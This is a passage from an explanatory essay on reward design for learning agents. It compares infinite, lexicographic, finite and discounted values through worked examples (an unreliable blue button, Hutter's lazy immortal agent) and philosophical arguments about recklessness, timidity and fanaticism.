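Skalse and colleagues say the agents in the last result failed gracefully, because they improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. A designer who considers a collision infinitely bad would probably disagree. The agents had their priorities in the right order but had not learned how to avoid collisions. A learner with a finite penalty faces the same difficulty. The guarantees also apply only to the final policy, so an agent may cause harm while it learns.

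### Learning safety first from recorded data

An agent can avoid causing harm during training if it learns from recorded data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent this way, first to reduce a safety cost and then to increase its reward, while keeping it close to the behaviour in the data. Over 250 test runs on each of twelve simulated robot tasks, the agent's average safety cost stayed within the limit on every task.

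The method isn't strictly lexicographic. In the reward stage, the agent only has to keep the cost below a budget, and within that budget it can accept more risk for more reward. The results fit this description, since a competing method called FISOR had both lower cost and lower reward on all twelve tasks. An agent that put safety first would have preferred FISOR's policies.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with fixed penalties in a driving simulator that recorded costs for crashes and speeding. Their agent reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased its reward while keeping both costs within their limits. The comparison agent was trained to maximize its reward minus the speeding cost and minus 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 times the crash cost. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and larger ones didn't reliably reduce crashes.

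This is good evidence that large fixed weights can make learning from recorded data difficult. It is weaker evidence that no finite weight would be right, since the weights may have interfered with training without changing which policy was best. The staged method also uses a finite weight. During the reward stage, it multiplies the safety cost by a weight that rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget, and subtracts the result. So the test mainly supports learning in stages and adjusting the weight, rather than choosing a large weight at the start.

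### Learning from preferences

Alexander's other remedy is preference-based learning, in which the agent learns from a teacher's comparisons instead of numerical rewards. He says this "nicely side-steps the problems". The cancer program that compared whole courses of treatment shows that this method can work without a score for death.

But many methods turn the comparisons back into numbers. They look for a score for each clip of behaviour such that clips with higher scores tend to win. A common formula for the probability that a teacher prefers a clip with score a to one with score b is

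1/(1 + e^−(a − b)).

Suppose a teacher who values blue at ω compares two clips of 50 presses from the two-button game. One clip contains a single blue reward and 49 zeros, and the other contains 50 red rewards. The teacher always prefers the first. A clip's score is the sum of its rewards, with red fixed at 1 and blue at an unknown M. If M is 60, the formula gives a probability of 99.995% that the teacher prefers the blue clip. Raising M to a million would add only 0.005 percentage points, so fitting the data does very little to push M above 60.

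A planner that uses the learned M of 60 and doesn't discount leaves blue after press 64. The learned M is again a finite stand-in for the infinite reward, and it is far smaller than the one Alexander criticised. Clips of 1,000 presses would raise M above 1,000, but the planner would still leave blue, only later, just as it does when the designer raises M by hand.

The program could instead fit two scores and compare them lexicographically. This would agree with the teacher's choices, but so would a single score with any M above 50. A finite set of comparisons between clips of limited length can't show whether the teacher values blue at ω or at a large enough finite number, so the designer has to decide in advance that the agent should treat blue as infinitely better.

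This restriction doesn't apply to programs that learn to predict the preferred clip directly, without scoring each clip. They can rank one blue reward above any number of red ones. But the teacher still has to compare clips of finite length, and in this game the length can change which clip the teacher prefers. For example, the teacher might compare the opening presses of "always blue" and "red once, then blue forever". After 50 presses both have six blue rewards, so the teacher prefers the second policy for its extra red reward. After 64 presses, always blue has seven blue rewards and the other policy still has six, so the same teacher prefers always blue.

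## A blue button that may have stopped paying

So far, planners that knew the schedule could be certain that the next blue reward would arrive on time. Suppose the blue button may have broken, and a broken button never gives another reward. The planner still knows the schedule and remembers its presses, but it assigns only probability q to the button still working. Alexander doesn't consider this case, but it challenges his ideal of the patient agent, because the ω that the agent waits for may never come.

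Suppose a planner replaces ω with M, doesn't discount, and compares red with only the next blue reward, n presses away. Waiting brings in qM on average and red brings in n, so the planner waits only if qM is more than n. With q = 0.01 and M = 1,000,000, qM is 10,000, so the planner waits for a reward 8,192 presses away but not for one 16,384 presses away.

Looking only at the next reward is too strict a test when the planner doubts the button, though it was safe when the planner was sure. A reward would prove that the button works, and the planner could then collect more. After press 16,384, a working button still has six rewards worth waiting for. Counting all six, the planner expects to gain about 33,000 units by trying the button, even if the button has only a 1% chance of working. It also accepts the wait of 32,768 presses but refuses 65,536, while a planner that was sure of the button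 would accept 524,288.

A discounting agent that keeps ω waits whenever q is positive, however large n is, just as it accepted every gamble on ω in a single choice.

### Doubt that never runs out

With a fully reliable schedule, the agent can lose only one wait this way, because q falls to 0 if the due press gives nothing, and the agent then turns to red. The loss has no limit if a missed reward leaves it uncertain whether the blue button still gives rewards.

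Suppose a working button now gives a reward only half the time when one is due. Each missed reward halves the odds that the button works but never brings them to 0. The agent has just pressed the blue button for the 1,024th time and puts the odds that it works at 1 to 99.

| Misses | Blue presses needed | Chance that the button works | Planner with M = 1,000,000 | Agent with ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
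| 0 | 1,024 | 1 in 100 | waits | waits |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1 in 199 | waits | waits |
| 2 | 4,096 | 1 in 397 | waits | waits |
| 3 | 8,192 | 1 in 793 | leaves for red | waits |
| 14 | 16,777,216 | about 1 in 1.6 million | on red | waits |
| 20 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1 in 104 million | on red | waits |

At one press per second, the planner with M spends about two hours on the blue button after it has stopped giving rewards. The agent with ω has spent 34 years on it by the twentieth miss and will never leave. That agent collects nothing from the start of the test, while red would have given it a reward of 1 on every press.

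### The case against chasing slim chances

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call an agent that behaves this way "infinity-obsessed", meaning that it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for sure. They imagine our distant descendants, who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. These descendants can spend their resources on building an extremely good society or on researching ways to get the infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably put nearly everything into the research. They will grow more and more certain that it is hopeless, but will continue unless they become completely certain.

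Infinity obsession would also distort the reasons for sensible choices. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life improves the odds of being alive when someone discovers how to provide infinite value, while the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

The best argument for a finite M here is that it gives the agent a point at which to stop. But M also controls how long the agent waits for a working button. If a designer raises M to a trillion to keep the planner on blue for longer, the planner will also act on less likely rewards. Even if it looks only at the next reward, it will then wait 8,192 presses on a one-in-100-million chance of getting it.

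M limits the value of each blue reward but not their total, so the protection also has a gap. Suppose a planner that doesn't discount rewards must choose between a sure reward of 1 and a one-in-a-trillion chance of ten million blue rewards. With M = 1,000,000, the gamble is worth 10, so the planner takes it. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory of value reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff makes the gamble better. A planner that adds up blue rewards without discounting is reckless in this sense, even though M is finite.

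Such a planner can even meet an infinite expected value. Imagine a lottery that gives 2 blue rewards with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible result adds M to the expected total, and there are endlessly many of them, so the total has no limit. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle in probability theory. Whatever the lottery pays out, the planner would rather hand the winnings back for a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values, has to give up at least one of two principles:

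- If a gamble is better than every possible outcome of another gamble, it is better than that other gamble.
- If one gamble turns out at least as well as another no matter what happens, it is at least as good.

Discounting limits the total value of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a blue reward on every press forever is worth only 100 million, so the planner won't give up a sure reward of 1 for a chance below one in 100 million, however many blue rewards it could bring.

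### What it costs to refuse

An agent whose values have an upper bound has to turn down some offers that look excellent. In Beckstead and Thomas's opening story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

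Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every trade reckless and refusing even one timid. Refusing means that, at that point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny loss in probability. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive, an option they mostly leave aside.

A forum reply, *puzzles for some*, objects that an agent needn't judge each trade by its expected result if doing so serves its aims worse overall. This is sensible advice for the devil's trades, since someone who decided in advance to stop after a hundred would have a 90% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ years. But it doesn't help at the broken button, because the agent with ω already judges whole plans, and every plan that gives up on blue scores lower than staying with it.

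Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument against timidity that doesn't rely on the devil's trades looking attractive. Imagine a machine that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Suppose a timid theory holds that this is no worse than saving any number of lives, however large, with probability 0.099.

1. Improve the machine so that, when it is activated, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This is plainly better, since at worst it saves one life fewer.
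2. Improve it again, so that it saves 100,000 lives in the 99% of cases and 998 in the rest. This is better still.
3. After a thousand such steps, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives in the 99% of cases and none in the rest, so its overall chance of saving anyone is 0.099.
4. By transitivity, the last machine is better than the first. The timid theory denied this.

Their other objections are about how a ceiling distorts choices. If value levels off, a person might prefer a coin flip that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails to one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. How much good an action does would also depend on how much good already exists in remote galaxies that nobody can affect, since that helps determine how near the ceiling the world is. And a ceiling can make long shots attractive. In a utopia whose historians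 can't quite rule out a horrible past, an action that helps a few people only if the past was horrible could be better than one that helps everyone only if the past was good, because a good past would already put the world close to the ceiling.

A planner that discounts blue rewards avoids the objection about galaxies because it assigns the same value to a reward at a given delay, no matter what it or anyone else has collected. But discounting gives distant rewards almost no weight, which is why the planner left a working button after 1,024 presses.

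Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, goes further and accepts the slim chances. Harris's *Summary* of the paper illustrates the choice with a donation of £1,500. One charity will almost certainly save a life with mosquito nets. The other is very unlikely to succeed, but hopes to create simulated brains in which valuable life could continue indefinitely. Wilkinson argues that a theory that always prefers the sure, modest good has to reject attractive trade-offs like the devil's. It must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Its rankings will depend on events the choice can't affect, even ones in ancient Egypt. And they will often differ from the rankings the person already knows they would make after learning more. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison.

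These arguments concern finite payoffs, but Beckstead and Thomas show how they extend to ω. Suppose an agent would give up a sure reward for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge finite payoff. If it ranks ω above that payoff, it should be at least as willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of ω. So anyone who agrees with Wilkinson about large finite goods and believes a blue reward is better than any finite good should stay at the broken button.

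By Alexander's stipulation, the agent with ω is right to stay. It forgoes about a billion red rewards by spending 34 years on the dead button, but those count for less than any chance of a blue one. The planner with M leaves after two hours, when there is still a 1-in-793 chance that the button works, which by the same standard is a serious mistake. But the example also makes that standard hard to believe, since a designer who would switch the agent off after a year or two without a blue reward doesn't value blue at ω.

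Suppose the designer is 99% confident that a blue reward is worth 1,000,000 and gives 1% to its being worth ω. A natural approach is to weight each valuation by its probability, which gives blue the pair (0.01, 990,000). The first entry is above 0, so the agent behaves exactly as if the designer had been certain of ω. Beckstead and Thomas prove a similar result for finite payoffs. If someone handles uncertainty about values this way, any confidence in a reckless theory makes their preferences reckless. They suggest that this may be a reason to doubt the method. The designer could instead follow the single theory they find most credible, which here would mean using M.

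### A cut-off for small chances

A designer could also keep ω and tell the agent to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should do the same. (It is unrelated to discounting for delay.) The simple version fails because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different ones. Ten happy years could go in countless ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, so the agent would ignore all of them.

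Beckstead and Thomas repair it by having the agent set aside the extreme results of each gamble. If the chance of a result at least as good as x is below a cut-off, the agent uses x only to break ties. It treats extremely bad results the same way. With a cut-off of one in a million, the agent at the unreliable blue button leaves after the fourteenth miss, after 194 days of pressing.

This is more reasonable than staying forever, but the change is abrupt. After the thirteenth miss, the button has about a 1 in 811,000 chance of working, which outweighs any number of red rewards. One more miss lowers the chance to about 1 in 1.6 million, and a single red reward then outweighs it. Beckstead and Thomas object that no cut-off seems to exclude all and only the objectionable long shots, since a gamble just above it is hardly better than one just below.

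### Waiting when nothing is broken

An agent can also wait forever for a reward that it could take at any time. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about a bottle of EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it, since the wine would always be better a year later. An owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is the worst result.

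The philosopher Cliff Landesman raised the same problem about a charitable trust. Suppose a trust has £1 million and earns 5% a year after inflation. It could give away about £11.5 million after 50 years or £131 million after 100. Trustees who want to give as much as possible always have a reason to wait another year, and if they always wait, the trust never helps anyone.

Hutter gives a version with a learning agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Each day, the agent chooses between work, which gives a reward of 0, and holiday, which can give 1. To earn l days of holiday in a row, it must first work √l days in a row. So 2 days of work earn 4 days off, and 10 days of work earn 100.

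If the agent knows it will live for m days, its best plan is to do all its work first, working for s days and then resting for s², where s + s² = m. With 110 days to live, it works for 10 and rests for 100. With 10,100 days, it works for 100 and collects a reward of 10,000, while alternating between 2 days of work and 4 days off would yield only about 6,733. With 1,001,000 days, it works for 1,000 and rests for a million.

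As the agent's life gets longer, its first holiday comes later, even though the share of its life spent working falls from about 9% to 1% to 0.1%. If the agent plans for an endless life by letting m grow without limit, the holiday never comes. The agent works every day and its total reward is 0, the lowest possible.

The wine, the trust and the holidays in these puzzles have only finite values on any given date, so replacing ω with a finite number doesn't prevent the problem. The critic's growing reward can even create it. When that reward counted every press since the last blue reward, the best plan was to save blue for the final press of the run, so an agent that planned for longer and longer runs would put off blue forever.

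Unlike the wine's owner, an agent with Alexander's blue button can wait for the next reward without giving up earlier ones. If the button works and the agent always presses it, the agent keeps collecting rewards and never reaches a last one. If it discounts a true ω, it also has a best policy. The wine's owner has no best policy because, whatever date the owner picks, a later one is always better.

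Even rewards that arrive along the way can leave an agent with nothing if it has to give them back, though Alexander's game never takes back a blue reward. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe an agent that makes the greatest possible profit on each of an infinite series of transactions and ends up worse off than one that makes the least. For example, each transaction could let the agent either take one banknote to keep, or take ten and then return the oldest one it holds. Taking the ten always gains nine notes, but the agent eventually hands back every note it receives. If it could complete the series, it would have none left, while an agent that took one note each time would have infinitely many.

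### A ceiling or a closing date

The puzzle disappears when the lifetime is known. If the wine's owner has 40 years to live, the best time to drink the wine is at the end of the fortieth year. Hutter's agent also has a best plan when its lifetime is known, and Hutter considers its long stretch of work exactly right for any finite lifetime.

A limit on the reward helps in a different way. Suppose the wine's quality after t years is 100 × (1 − 1/2ᵗ), so it improves every year but never reaches 100. There is still no best year to drink it, but after seven years the quality is about 99.2, and waiting longer can add less than one point. An owner who is content with a quality within one point of 100 can drink it then.

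If the owner also discounts future rewards, there is a best year. Once the discounted ceiling falls below the discounted value of the wine in some earlier year, no later year can be better, so there are only finitely many years to compare. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the sixth year is best.

When rewards arrive over time, their total must be limited as well as each individual reward. Hutter's agent never receives more than 1 a day, but over an endless life the sum can grow without limit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, the discounted total can't exceed 100, and the agent stops postponing its time off. Its best plan is to work for 11 days, take 121 days off and repeat.

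Discounting isn't enough if the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Trustees who multiply the value of a gift by 0.97 for each year of delay still gain by waiting when the fund grows by 5% a year, because 1.05 × 0.97 is about 1.02. They will never pay anything out unless someone sets a closing date for the trust.
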